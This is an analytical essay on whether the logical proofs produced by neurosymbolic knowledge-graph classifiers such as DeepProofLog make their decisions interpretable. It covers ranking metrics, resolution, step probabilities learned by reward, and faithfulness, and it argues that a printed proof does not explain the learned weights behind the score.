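# Does a logical proof explain a classifier's decision? The interpretability of proof-producing neurosymbolic models

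## Knowledge graphs, rules and proofs

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which adjust many numerical weights until their outputs fit a set of examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to explicit facts. Part of its appeal is the hope of seeing why a system gave a particular answer. People find it hard to say how a neural network alone produced its output, but a rule-based system can list the facts and rules that led to its answer. Some neurosymbolic classifiers return such a list, a logical proof, with each decision. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the proofs make its system's decisions "fully interpretable". Whether that follows depends on what a proof contains and what "interpretable" means. Most of the evidence comes from one task, completing knowledge graphs.

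### Facts, missing facts and ranks

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a relation. For example, locatedIn(france, europe) links france to europe by the relation locatedIn. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) formally defines the graph as a set of triples (a, r, b), where a and b come from a fixed set of entities and r from a fixed set of relations. Well-known graphs such as YAGO and DBpedia cover millions of people, places and films, but researchers usually test on smaller ones, such as WN18RR and Family. WN18RR holds information about English words and has 40,943 entities and 11 relations. Family has about 3,000 entities and 12 kinship relations.

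Every knowledge graph omits much of what is true. DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023) point out in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* that a statement missing from a graph may be false, or nobody may have entered it. Knowledge-graph completion is the task of predicting which missing statements are true.

In practice, researchers treat completion as ranking. A query leaves one place open, as in locatedIn(italy, ?). The model scores every candidate entity and sorts them, and the rank of the correct entity is one plus the number of candidates that scored strictly higher. Many queries have more than one correct answer. For example, Italy lies in both Europe and southern Europe. Evaluators therefore use the filtered setting, in which they remove the other known correct answers before computing the rank, so that a model is not penalized for placing southern_europe above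 europe.

Two measures each summarize the ranks in a single number. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries. Hits@k is the share of queries for which the correct entity ranks in the top k. Suppose a model answers three queries as follows.

| Query | Correct entity | Rank | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| locatedIn(italy, ?) | europe | 1 | 1.0 |
| locatedIn(iraq, ?) | asia | 2 | 0.5 |
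| neighbourOf(turkey, ?) | greece | 10 | 0.1 |

The MRR is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.533. Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. Moving asia from second place to first would add 0.167 to the MRR, while moving greece from tenth to ninth would add less than 0.004. Neither change would affect Hits@10. Eiter and colleagues therefore recommend Hits@k when a user can look over a short list of answers, and MRR when checking each answer takes effort.

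Both measures also depend on the number of candidates. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) ranks each correct entity against 50 others drawn at random, and Jiao and colleagues use 200. If 400 wrong entities in a graph of 40,000 score higher than the right one, the right one ranks 401st against the whole graph. A random draw of 200 contains, on average, two of those 400, so the same scores would place the right entity around third. An MRR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the candidate set. It also does not measure the quality of a model's reasons, because a model that reaches the right entity on poor grounds earns the same rank as one that reaches it on good grounds.

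### Rules and resolution

A rule is an if-then statement with variables. The one that serves as an example here is

locatedIn(X, Z) ← neighbourOf(X, Y), locatedIn(Y, Z)

Capital letters stand for variables and lower-case words for particular entities. Each expression of the form relation(…, …) is an atom. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head of the rule, and those to the right form its body. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard reading, in which the head holds whenever all the atoms in the body hold. So if X neighbours Y, and Y lies in Z, then X lies in Z. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so one procedure can handle both facts and rules.

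Experts write some rules by hand, and programs learn others from the graph. AnyBURL, the rule learner that Eiter and colleagues study, takes random walks from entity to entity and turns the paths into rules by replacing the entities with variables. A common measure of a rule's quality is its confidence, which is the number of cases in which body and head both hold divided by the number in which the body holds. One rule might be that people speak the languages of the country they live in. If 100 person-language pairs satisfy the body, and the graph records that the person speaks the language in 70 of them, the confidence is 0.7. The other 30 may include both real exceptions and facts that nobody entered. A learned rule is in this sense a regularity with exceptions. Eiter and colleagues say that typical rule sets contain millions of rules, more than any expert could review.

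A program proves a query by working backwards from it. It treats the query as a goal and looks for clauses (rules or facts) whose head matches it. This matching is called unification, and it finds values for the variables that make two atoms identical. For example, locatedIn(X, europe) and locatedIn(italy, Y) unify under the substitution {X/italy, Y/europe}, which makes both locatedIn(italy, europe). But locatedIn(X, europe) and locatedIn(italy, asia) do not unify, because no value of X makes europe and asia identical. In ordinary logic programming, two different names never match, even if their meanings are similar.

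A resolution step uses unification to replace one goal with another. A goal is a list of atoms A₁, …, Aₙ to be proved. The program takes the leftmost atom A₁ and picks a clause H ← B₁, …, Bₘ whose head H unifies with A₁ under some substitution θ. It replaces A₁ with the clause's body and applies θ to the entire list, giving the new goal (B₁, …, Bₘ, A₂, …, Aₙ)θ. If the clause is a fact, its body is empty, so A₁ is removed and nothing takes its place. The proof succeeds once the list is empty, and an attempt fails when no clause has a head that unifies with the leftmost atom.

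Suppose a small graph contains only two facts, neighbourOf(italy, france) and locatedIn(france, europe). With the rule above, the proof of locatedIn(italy, europe) takes three steps.

1. No fact matches the goal locatedIn(italy, europe), but the head of the rule does, under {X/italy, Z/europe}. The body of the rule replaces the goal, which becomes: neighbourOf(italy, Y), locatedIn(Y, europe).
2. The leftmost atom, neighbourOf(italy, Y), unifies with the fact neighbourOf(italy, france) under {Y/france}. It drops out. Because the substitution applies to the rest of the list as well, what remains is: locatedIn(france, europe).
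3. This atom is identical to a fact in the graph. It drops out too, the list is empty, and the proof is complete.

At the last step, the program could also have applied the rule again, because the rule's head unifies with locatedIn(france, europe). The new goal would have been to find a neighbour of France that lies in Europe, and this branch would have failed because the graph lists no neighbour of France. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, describe the search as alternating between "or" and "and", because the program needs only one working clause to prove an atom but must prove every atom in that clause's body. In a graph of realistic size, the number of branches grows quickly. Jiao and colleagues report that one method of listing the relevant rule instances in advance produced 18,071 instances on the Family test set for proofs up to one level deep and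 181,095 for proofs up to three. A query may also have several successful proofs that use different facts.

A successful proof shows that the query follows from the facts and rules, but the rule may still be wrong. Turkey neighbours Greece and Greece lies in Europe, so the same three steps prove locatedIn(turkey, europe), a query that Jiao and colleagues label false in one of their examples.

### Scores without proofs, and networks inside proofs

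The strongest rivals of rule-based systems in knowledge-graph completion use no proofs. They learn an embedding for each entity and relation, that is, a vector of numbers with no stated meaning, and compute a score from the vectors. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) represents an entity as a list of complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, and a relation as a list of angles. To score a fact with first entity h, relation r and second entity t, the model rotates each point of h by the matching angle of r and measures how far the result lies from t. The distance is ‖h ∘ r − t‖, where ∘ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and a shorter distance means a better score. Suppose each entity is a single point on a circle of radius 1, with italy at 20 degrees, europe at 110 and asia at 200, and locatedIn rotates by 90 degrees. Rotated italy lands on europe and 1.41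 away from asia, so europe ranks first. Training moves the points and angles until known facts have short distances and corrupted ones, in which a different entity replaces the right one, have long distances. Such a model can learn regularities that resemble rules. If the angles of two relations add up to those of a third, for example, the third behaves as their combination. But to fit the neighbour rule exactly, neighbourOf would have to rotate by 0 degrees, and neighbouring countries would then share the same points. The model can therefore only approximate the rule, and its calculation never uses France as an intermediate step.

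Researchers who want both learning and proofs have put neural networks in three places in the proof system. In DeepProbLog, a network supplies facts with their probabilities, such as the probability that a handwritten digit is a 3. In the neural theorem provers of Rocktäschel and Riedel, vectors match symbols approximately, so a rule about grandfatherOf can apply to a query about grandpaOf. In DeepProofLog, a network chooses and weights the steps by giving each possible next goal a probability. All of these systems can print something that looks like the Italy proof, and learned numbers help determine how much weight the proof gets.

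### Four things people call interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced afterwards, which may not reveal how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, then insisted on distinguishing faithful explanations, which are true to the model, from plausible ones, which merely convince people. These distinctions give four separate properties: people can inspect the computation, the explanation is faithful, the explanation is plausible, and a person understands the decision.

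Anyone can check the Italy proof by hand in a minute, but Lipton denied that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Interpretability depends largely on whether a reader must understand the whole model or only the steps behind a single prediction. A system with a million rules can produce a three-step proof, and a reader who checks those steps learns little about the rest of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can read every weight of a neural network and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not understand how it works.

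An explanation is **faithful** when it accurately represents the process that produced the prediction. The Italy proof is faithful if the model ranked europe first because of that derivation, but not if a distance between vectors had already determined the ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Some researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something.

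Neurosymbolic researchers are now fairly careful in their usage on this point. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also worked on DeepProofLog, states that explanations from an explicit symbolic component are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves show how the neural component produced its symbols. It describes neurosymbolic models as typically "interpretable by design", provided that the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts.

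Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The paper studies explanations that pick out parts of an input. One test keeps only the parts that the explanation cites and checks whether the model's score holds up, while another deletes those parts and checks whether the score falls. Proofs could have the same problem. If a query has two independent proofs and the system prints only one, the facts in the printed proof are enough for the conclusion, but deleting them does not change the result because the conclusion still follows from the other proof.

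An explanation is **plausible** if people find it convincing. "Italy is in Europe because it borders France, and France is in Europe" will satisfy most readers, though a geographer may object to the rule behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that use a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, to produce a text for each decision. The text can read well, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the decision. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) finds a similar gap in a newer method, which turns a language model's internal state into an English description and tests the description by converting it back. A description can carry enough information to pass that test and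 still misdescribe what the state does.

**Understanding.** DeLong and colleagues report that definitions of interpretability vary, but that the literature generally takes it to mean that a human can understand the system. That depends on the reader, so we cannot establish it by looking at the explanation alone. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of explanations for fake-review detection, warns that users may find formally faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict the model's behaviour from its explanation, a test that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes in its survey of evaluation methods. Someone who understands the Italy proof should be able to say what happens to it when neighbourOf(italy, france) is removed from the graph. The proof alone does not show whether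 the model's ranking would also change.

Helping users make better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would quickly learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though those words played no part in the model's answer.

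## The claim that a proof makes a decision fully interpretable

Many methods explain a decision after the model has made it. DeepProofLog's proofs are part of the decision, because the system scores a query by adding up the probabilities of its proofs. That makes it one of the stronger candidates for an interpretable model. But how much a proof explains about a score depends on where those probabilities come from.

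### From clauses to scores

DeepProofLog extends the stochastic logic program, an older formalism. Every clause in such a program carries a fixed number, which is the probability that the prover (the program that searches for proofs) picks that clause when it has to prove an atom of the clause's relation. The numbers of all clauses about the same relation add up to 1. In an example from Jiao and colleagues, the fact locatedIn(iraq, asia) carries the number 0.1. This means that a prover working on a locatedIn atom tries this fact one time in ten, not that Iraq probably lies outside Asia.

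In DeepProbLog, 0.1 would instead be the probability that the fact is true, and the probability of a query is the total probability of the "possible worlds" (combinations of true and false facts) in which the query has at least one proof. The computation this requires can grow extremely fast with the number of facts. Winters, Marra and colleagues (2021) therefore put the probabilities on derivations instead of worlds in *DeepStochLog*, the direct predecessor of DeepProofLog, and found that inference and learning scaled much better.

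A derivation d is a sequence of goals G₀, G₁, …, Gₙ, in which one resolution step leads from each goal to the next. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(d) = p(G₁ | G₀) × p(G₂ | G₁) × … × p(Gₙ | Gₙ₋₁)

The success probability of a query q is the sum of p(d) over all derivations d that start from q and end in a completed proof.

Suppose the query is locatedIn(turkey, asia), and the program has the neighbour rule and a small graph in which Turkey neighbours Iraq, Iran and Greece. Iraq and Iran are in Asia, and Greece is in Europe. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this.

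| Derivation | Apply the rule | Choose a neighbour | Match the last atom to a fact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through Iraq | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| through Iran | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| through Greece | 0.9 | 0.09 | fails | 0 |

The missing 0.1 in the first step and 0.05 in the last go to options that end in failure, such as giving up. The success probability is 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78, so a prover that follows these probabilities would find a proof 78 times in 100. This describes the prover and doesn't mean there is a 78 percent chance that Turkey lies in Asia.

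### How the network sets the probabilities

In a classical stochastic logic program, the clause weights are fixed, so the prover chooses among Turkey's neighbours in the same proportions whether the query is about Asia or Europe. DeepProofLog replaces these weights with a neural network that takes the whole current goal as input, so it can favour Iraq when the rest of the goal contains Asia and Greece when it contains Europe.

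The network builds its picture of a goal in layers. Every relation, entity and variable has a learned embedding. A learned function combines the embeddings of a relation and its arguments into one vector for the atom, and a sum, an average or another network combines the atoms' vectors into one vector e for the goal. To compare the current goal G with a possible next goal G′, the system takes the dot product of their vectors, which means that it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

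p(G′ | G) = exp(e_G · e_G′) / Σ exp(e_G · e_H)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal H that the prover could reach by resolving the leftmost atom of G. If the dot products for Iraq, Iran and Greece are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the table.

The rules and facts thus determine which steps are possible, and the vectors determine how likely each one is. A printed proof shows the steps but not why Iraq scored 2 and Iran 1, and a reader would not learn this from the vectors either.

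Jiao and colleagues also prove that DeepProofLog can approximate any probability distribution over derivations arbitrarily closely. Their construction needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are distinct goals, but the vectors in their knowledge-graph experiments had only 64, so the trained models are less flexible than the theorem allows. Flexibility helps accuracy, but for a reader it means that the rules hardly constrain how the network divides probability among valid proofs. The network may assign one proof a higher probability than another because of anything the vectors encode.

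### Training by reward

Jiao and colleagues train the network by treating proving as a Markov decision process, a standard model of tasks in which an agent chooses an action in some state, moves to a new state and may collect a reward. The state is the current goal. An action is the choice of a clause and the substitution that makes the clause match, and resolution then determines the next state. The agent's policy, meaning its probability for each action in each state, is the softmax above.

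The agent earns +1 when it completes a proof of a true query and −1 when it completes a proof of a false one. Everything else earns 0, including a failed attempt. The expected reward for the true query about Turkey and Asia is therefore +0.78, its success probability. Over a training set of queries qᵢ, with label yᵢ = 1 for true and 0 for false, the total is

J = Σ (2yᵢ − 1) × p_success(qᵢ)

J increases as the success probability of true queries rises and that of false queries falls. Every completed proof of the false query locatedIn(turkey, europe) subtracts a point, so training makes some step of that proof less likely.

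The reward depends only on the label and on whether the proof reaches its end. A proof of a true query gets a reward of +1 whether it rests on a sound geographical rule or on a coincidence in the graph. The network can learn that a step is unreliable only if the same kind of step also proves false queries in the training set.

The success probability is also a poor guide to how confident anyone should be. Jiao and colleagues show that, for any single query, J pushes the network in the same direction as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probabilities. Over many queries, the two can have different optima. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 queries, so it gives them all the same success probability p, and 60 of them are true. Then J equals 60p − 40p, or 20p, which is highest at p = 1, while cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6, the actual share of true queries.

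When there are few possible goals, a program can compute the expected rewards exactly by working backwards from the ends of the derivations. Knowledge graphs produce far too many goals for this, so the paper uses proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method, for them. The program samples derivations from the current policy and compares each reward with a second network's estimate. It then makes the steps of better-than-expected derivations more likely and the steps of worse-than-expected ones less likely, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.

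Sampling does not guarantee a good policy. In the paper's other experiment, the system adds two long numbers from images of their handwritten digits. With 100 digits in each number, the exact version got 37.8 percent of the sums right and the sampling version got none.

### What the paper claims and what it offers in support

The DeepProofLog paper is mainly about speed, and the claim about interpretability takes up two sentences of its experiments section. In the first, which introduces the work on knowledge graphs, Jiao and colleagues write that the system learns to produce high-probability proofs for true queries and low-probability proofs for false ones, and that its decisions are "fully interpretable" because "each classification is expressed by a proof". In the second, which follows the table of results, they contrast DeepProofLog with the "partially latent reasoning" of two rivals,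 R2N and DCR. The abstract also lists interpretability among the benefits that logical inference on top of neural modules has been shown to "effectively guarantee". Jiao and colleagues seem to be repeating a common view in their field more than arguing for a new one.

In support, the paper displays two proof trees. The first is a depth-three proof that one word sense in WN18RR belongs to the topic area of another. The second proves an uncle relation in Family. The entities appear as numbers, as in uncle(2266, 2252), so a reader can follow the form of the reasoning without knowing whom or what it concerns. The trees show that the system finds multi-step proofs on graphs of some size, but two examples chosen by the authors cannot show what proofs usually look like. The paper reports no user study and does not test faithfulness, for instance by deleting a fact that a proof cites and checking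 whether the ranking changes. Its completion scores, slightly above those of the embedding model RotatE on both graphs, measure only accuracy.

One remark in the paper counts against the claim. Earlier systems used reinforcement learning to find paths from one entity to another in a knowledge graph. Jiao and colleagues say such paths can serve as explanations but "may be complex and hard to interpret". The facts in the Italy proof also form a path, from Italy to France and from France to Europe. If long paths are hard to interpret, long proofs of this kind should be too.

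### What is latent in R2N and DCR

The word "fully" makes sense largely in comparison with R2N and DCR. R2N, introduced in *Relational Reasoning Networks* (Marra, Diligenti and Giannini, 2021), gives every atom a vector with no predefined meaning. The rules determine which atoms exchange information. In the Italy example, a small neural network for the neighbour rule would use the vectors of neighbourOf(italy, france) and locatedIn(france, europe) to update the vector of locatedIn(italy, europe). A final network turns that vector into a score. Training can give the rule a large effect in some contexts and a small one in others. A reader can see which atoms the rule connects, but the networks determine how that connection affects the score.

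DCR, introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), is a harder case. Its networks generate a rule for each input, and the system then applies that rule symbolically. In the paper's example, the system recognizes a banana from the concepts soft, round and yellow. One network uses the concepts' embeddings to select the relevant ones, here round and yellow. Another determines whether each should be present or absent. This gives the rule "yellow and not round", which the system applies to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If yellow has degree 0.8 and round 0.1, then "not round" has degree 0.9, and the conjunction takes the lower value, 0.8. Anyone who has the rule and the degrees of truth can repeat this calculation.

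Barbiero and colleagues called the result "a totally interpretable decision". Two of them, Giannini and Marra, later co-wrote the DeepProofLog paper, which counts DCR as partly latent. This classification has some basis, because DCR's networks compose the rule itself from embeddings, whereas DeepProofLog's rules stay fixed. But DeepProofLog also has a latent part, closer to the final score. A reader can recompute the output of a DCR rule from the degrees of truth, but cannot recompute the 0.57 that DeepProofLog gives the proof through Iraq, because it is a product of numbers that come from the vectors.

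The comparison also leaves out SBR, a third logic-based system in the same table of results. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (Castellano Ontiveros, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) had graded the interpretability of all three rivals a few months earlier, and all five of its authors also worked on DeepProofLog. The paper called R2N less interpretable, SBR "highly interpretable" and DCR a middle ground. SBR starts from an embedding model's score for each atom and combines the scores strictly as the rules prescribe.

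| System | What the networks compute | What a reader can check without the networks |
|---|---|---|
| R2N | the atoms' vectors, their combination and the score | which atoms each rule connects |
| DCR | the rule for each case | the score, given the rule and the degrees of truth |
| SBR | a starting score for each atom | the final score, given the starting scores |
| DeepProofLog | the probability of each proof step | that every step follows from the rules and facts |

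DeepProofLog is clearly easier to inspect than R2N. Whether it is also easier to inspect than DCR and SBR depends on what a reader wants to know. DeepProofLog gives a better account of which derivations exist, while DCR and SBR give a better account of how the final number is computed.

### The argument in five premises

The paper moves directly from "each classification is expressed by a proof" to "fully interpretable". If "fully interpretable" means that a reader of the proof understands why the model decided as it did, this inference needs several more premises. I set out the complete argument below, with the best case for each premise.

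1. **Every decision has a proof.** By definition, the success probability is a sum over proofs, so a query without a proof scores 0. Any query with a positive success probability must have at least one derivation, and a simple program can check that derivation line by line.

2. **The proof settles the decision.** Nothing except proofs enters the definition of the success probability. If someone removes facts until no proof is left, the score falls to 0, whereas a text that a separate component writes after the decision could change completely without affecting the score.

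3. **The proof's rules give a good reason for the conclusion.** DeepProofLog uses 48 rules for Family and 28 for WN18RR, few enough for an expert to review them all, and training cannot invent new ones. It can also make a rule count for less where it tends to fail, as with Turkey and Europe. For the larger graphs in their earlier paper, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues kept the mined rules with the highest confidence, and such rules have mostly held among the known facts.

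4. **The model uses its symbols and rules as they read.** Resolution matches names exactly, so a step can never replace one relation with a similar one. In a knowledge graph the symbols also come ready-made, and no network has to recognize them in an image, where it might mistake one thing for another.

5. **Whoever reads the proof understands the decision.** The proofs consist of short rules in everyday vocabulary, such as "uncle" or "neighbour of". A reader can use them to work out which derivations fail when a fact disappears from the graph.

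The paper's only stated premise is that every decision has a proof. A defender could say that this is enough, because "fully interpretable" means only that people can inspect and check a derivation. That makes the claim nearly true by definition, but also very weak. Someone could rank the candidates with RotatE, run an ordinary prover on the top one and print any proof it found. Whenever the prover succeeded, that decision would also come with a valid proof, even though the proof played no part in making it.

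A different objection to the premise about good reasons is that a proof can make a decision interpretable even if its rules are poor, since an accurate account of a bad decision can be very useful to whoever has to correct the system. The premise still matters, because a proof looks like a justification and not just a record of what a program did. A reader who sees a valid proof is likely to take the conclusion as well supported.

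### Narrower claims, and doubts about the search

Marra and colleagues made a more careful claim in November 2026, a year after the DeepProofLog paper, whose last author was among them. Their claim holds only if the reasoning is bounded and the symbols keep the same meaning throughout. It best fits systems with neural predicates, such as DeepProbLog, in which the network passes only named symbols to the logic. Users can trace a prediction back to those symbols, correct a wrong one and perhaps retrain the model on the correction. Explaining how the network arrived at a symbol requires other methods, such as identifying the circuits that produce it. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, published in 2024, had already described a procedure based on this division, which first finds the symbols that the logical conclusion needs and then explains only the network outputs behind them.

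This version fits DeepProofLog's digit addition well. It fits the knowledge graphs less well, because the network there produces the probabilities of the proof steps rather than symbols, so what remains unexplained is how the proofs are weighed, not the facts they start from. The displayed proofs are short, which helps with the condition on complexity, although Marra and colleagues do not say how much reasoning is too much. Shared meaning is harder to judge, because the symbol neighbourOf has its ordinary meaning in the rule, but its vector may also encode other regularities. A model can reach correct answers by relying on such regularities, which is known as a reasoning shortcut.

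*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives "fully" a precise sense by calling a model completely interpretable for a particular user if the user's own reasoning reproduces its output on every possible input. Agreement on a sample of inputs does not guarantee agreement on the rest. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, again including Giannini and Marra, consider the ability to predict outputs necessary but not sufficient. They also require the model to discard irrelevant information, use concepts in the user's sense and have a form that the user can reason about. In their example, a model that computes "exactly one of these two inputs is true" is not interpretable to a student who can think only in weighted sums, because the student cannot reproduce it, but it is interpretable to a researcher who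 can reason in other ways too.

To meet this standard, DeepProofLog's proofs would have to let a reader predict its scores, or at least its rankings. The reader can work out which proofs exist, but to predict whether the system will rank asia above europe for Turkey when both have valid proofs, they would also need to know how the network weighs Iraq against Greece. Barbiero and colleagues exclude models that combine human concepts through an unconstrained deep network, because such a network has no structure for a user to reason about. In DeepProofLog, logic tightly constrains the derivations, but their weights can take almost any values. The evidence in the earlier DeepProofLog paper does not show that the system meets this definition, which two of that paper's authors helped to write.

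*Deep Arguing* (2026) still makes the strong claim that its classifier, which combines deep learning with formal argumentation, yields an interpretable graph and faithful explanations whatever network architecture it uses. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, defends neurosymbolic systems more modestly, arguing that what matters for safety is that the computation passes through checkpoints people can read and change before the output appears. When a system handles a refund request, for example, an auditor could inspect and correct the amount first. Proof steps are checkpoints of this kind, though Yang acknowledges that the similarity scoring inside each step of one neurosymbolic prover "stays opaque". This seems to be the better defence of DeepProofLog. Deleting a false fact from the graph removes every derivation that uses it, even if the whole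 decision is not interpretable, and that is a real advantage over editing the weights of a neural network.

Sceptics raise different objections to different kinds of system. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that logical rules extracted from a trained network often describe an approximation of its decisions and not the computation behind them. DeepProofLog avoids the simplest form of that problem because it runs its rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to DeepProofLog because it discusses systems in which a network guides a symbolic search, such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. A computer can check AlphaProof's finished proofs, but the system cannot explain why it tried a particular intermediate step. The paper concludes that the outputs are "transparent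 and verifiable" but that "decision-making is opaque". It also expects people to be able to read the rules that systems such as AnyBURL learn from knowledge graphs. Both judgements apply to DeepProofLog, which combines readable rules with a search that a network guides.

An opaque search does little harm in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes a theorem however it was found. Jiao and colleagues point out that a theorem prover looks for any valid proof, while their system has to weigh many proofs and give some of them low probability. For example, the neighbour rule gives a valid proof that Turkey lies in Europe, but the system should reject that statement. It can do so only through the learned probabilities, which the proof does not explain.

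## What the proof leaves out of the score

Jiao and colleagues illustrate their training method with Italy and Turkey. Their program contains the neighbour rule and four facts: Italy neighbours France, Turkey neighbours Greece, and France and Greece both lie in Europe. The appendix lists the Turkish fact this way, but the main text prints it as locatedIn(turkey, greece), apparently by mistake, since that would leave Turkey without a proof. The program proves both locatedIn(italy, europe), which the paper labels true, and locatedIn(turkey, europe), which it labels false.

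### Two proofs of the same form

Each proof applies the rule, matches a fact about a border and then matches a fact about Europe. With invented probabilities for these steps, the scores might be:

Italy, through France: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.84

Turkey, through Greece: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.09

Italy's score is 9.5 times Turkey's, and the whole difference comes from the first step. Only one clause, the neighbour rule, matches the first goal in either case, so a softmax over matching clauses alone would give it probability 1. The system therefore adds a False action, which ends the attempt in failure. In this example, the prover takes this action at the first step with probability 0.05 for Italy and 0.90 for Turkey.

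It makes sense for the difference to come this early, because the network's input is the current goal. By the third step of the Turkish proof, that goal is locatedIn(greece, europe), which no longer mentions Turkey. If training made this step less likely, it would also lower the score of every true statement whose proof passes through the same goal, such as that Bulgaria lies in Europe because it neighbours Greece. To lower Turkey's score without also lowering Bulgaria's, the model needs to assign a low probability while Turkey is still part of the goal.

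If the system treats failure as one more possible next goal, with its own vector, the formula for step probabilities gives the odds of applying the rule rather than giving up:

p(rule | G) / p(False | G) = exp(e_G · e_rule − e_G · e_False)

Here e_rule is the vector of the goal that results from applying the rule, and e_False is the vector of failure. The difference between the two dot products must be 2.94 to give odds of 19 to 1 for Italy, and −2.20 to give odds of 1 to 9 for Turkey. The model distinguishes the true statement from the false one by this difference, which does not appear in a proof.

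### Why the available proofs do not fix the score

The theorem that DeepProofLog can approximate any distribution over derivations shows how far this freedom extends. Its proof constructs suitable vectors directly. Every goal G gets a direction of its own, b_G, at right angles to all the others. The starting goal's vector is just its own direction, and the vector of each later goal G′, reached from G, is

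e_G′ = log p*(G′ | G) × b_G + b_G′

where p* is whatever probability someone wants the step to have. Because the directions are at right angles, the dot product of e_G and e_G′ is exactly log p*(G′ | G), and the softmax turns it back into p*(G′ | G).

Three-dimensional vectors are enough for the first step of the Italian proof. The starting goal gets the vector (1, 0, 0). The goal after the rule gets (−0.05, 1, 0), because log 0.95 is −0.05, and failure gets (−3.00, 0, 1), because log 0.05 is −3.00. The step then has probability 0.95. Replacing −0.05 with −2.30 and −3.00 with −0.11 lowers this probability to 0.10 and Italy's score from 0.84 to 0.09, even though the rules, the facts and the proof stay the same.

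If a query has at least one proof and at least one way to fail, its score can be almost any number between 0 and 1. The False action adds a way to fail even when the logic has none. The rules and facts determine which queries have no proof, and the network determines the score for the rest.

The theorem does not describe a trained model exactly. It covers only one query's derivations and assumes that no goal occurs twice, but Turkey's and Bulgaria's derivations share a goal. The trained vectors also have too few dimensions to give every goal its own direction, so changing one step probability will usually change others. These dependencies make the scores less arbitrary, but they don't help a reader much because they come from the geometry of the vectors, not from the rules.

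A classical stochastic logic program produces scores that a reader can check. In the example that Jiao and colleagues print for comparison, the neighbour rule has weight 0.2, the border between Turkey and Greece 0.1 and the location of Greece 0.1, so Turkey's score for Europe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002. Italy, which reaches Europe through Spain in this program, scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004. Anyone with the program can repeat both calculations and see that the difference comes from the weights of the two border facts. But such a program is crude. Lowering the weight of the rule would penalize Italy as much as Turkey, and lowering the weight of the Turkey–Greece border would affect every query that uses it. DeepProofLog gains accuracy by letting the weight of a step depend on the entire goal, which also prevents this kind of checking.

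### One proof out of many

DeepProofLog's score is a sum over all successful derivations. The longer version of the paper is therefore misleading when it describes each decision as "the result of the execution of a proof", which suggests a single derivation.

Germany has nine neighbours, all in Europe. Suppose a graph lists all nine, the network gives each the same probability, and the first and last steps have the same probabilities as they did for Italy. Each derivation then has probability 0.95 × 1/9 × 0.98, or 0.10, and the nine together give Germany a score of 0.93. A system that displays only the proof through France shows the source of just a ninth of that score. That proof's probability of 0.10 is barely higher than the 0.09 for the proof that places Turkey in Europe, although Germany's total score is more than ten times Turkey's. A reader who saw only these two proofs and their probabilities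 could not tell which statement the model accepts.

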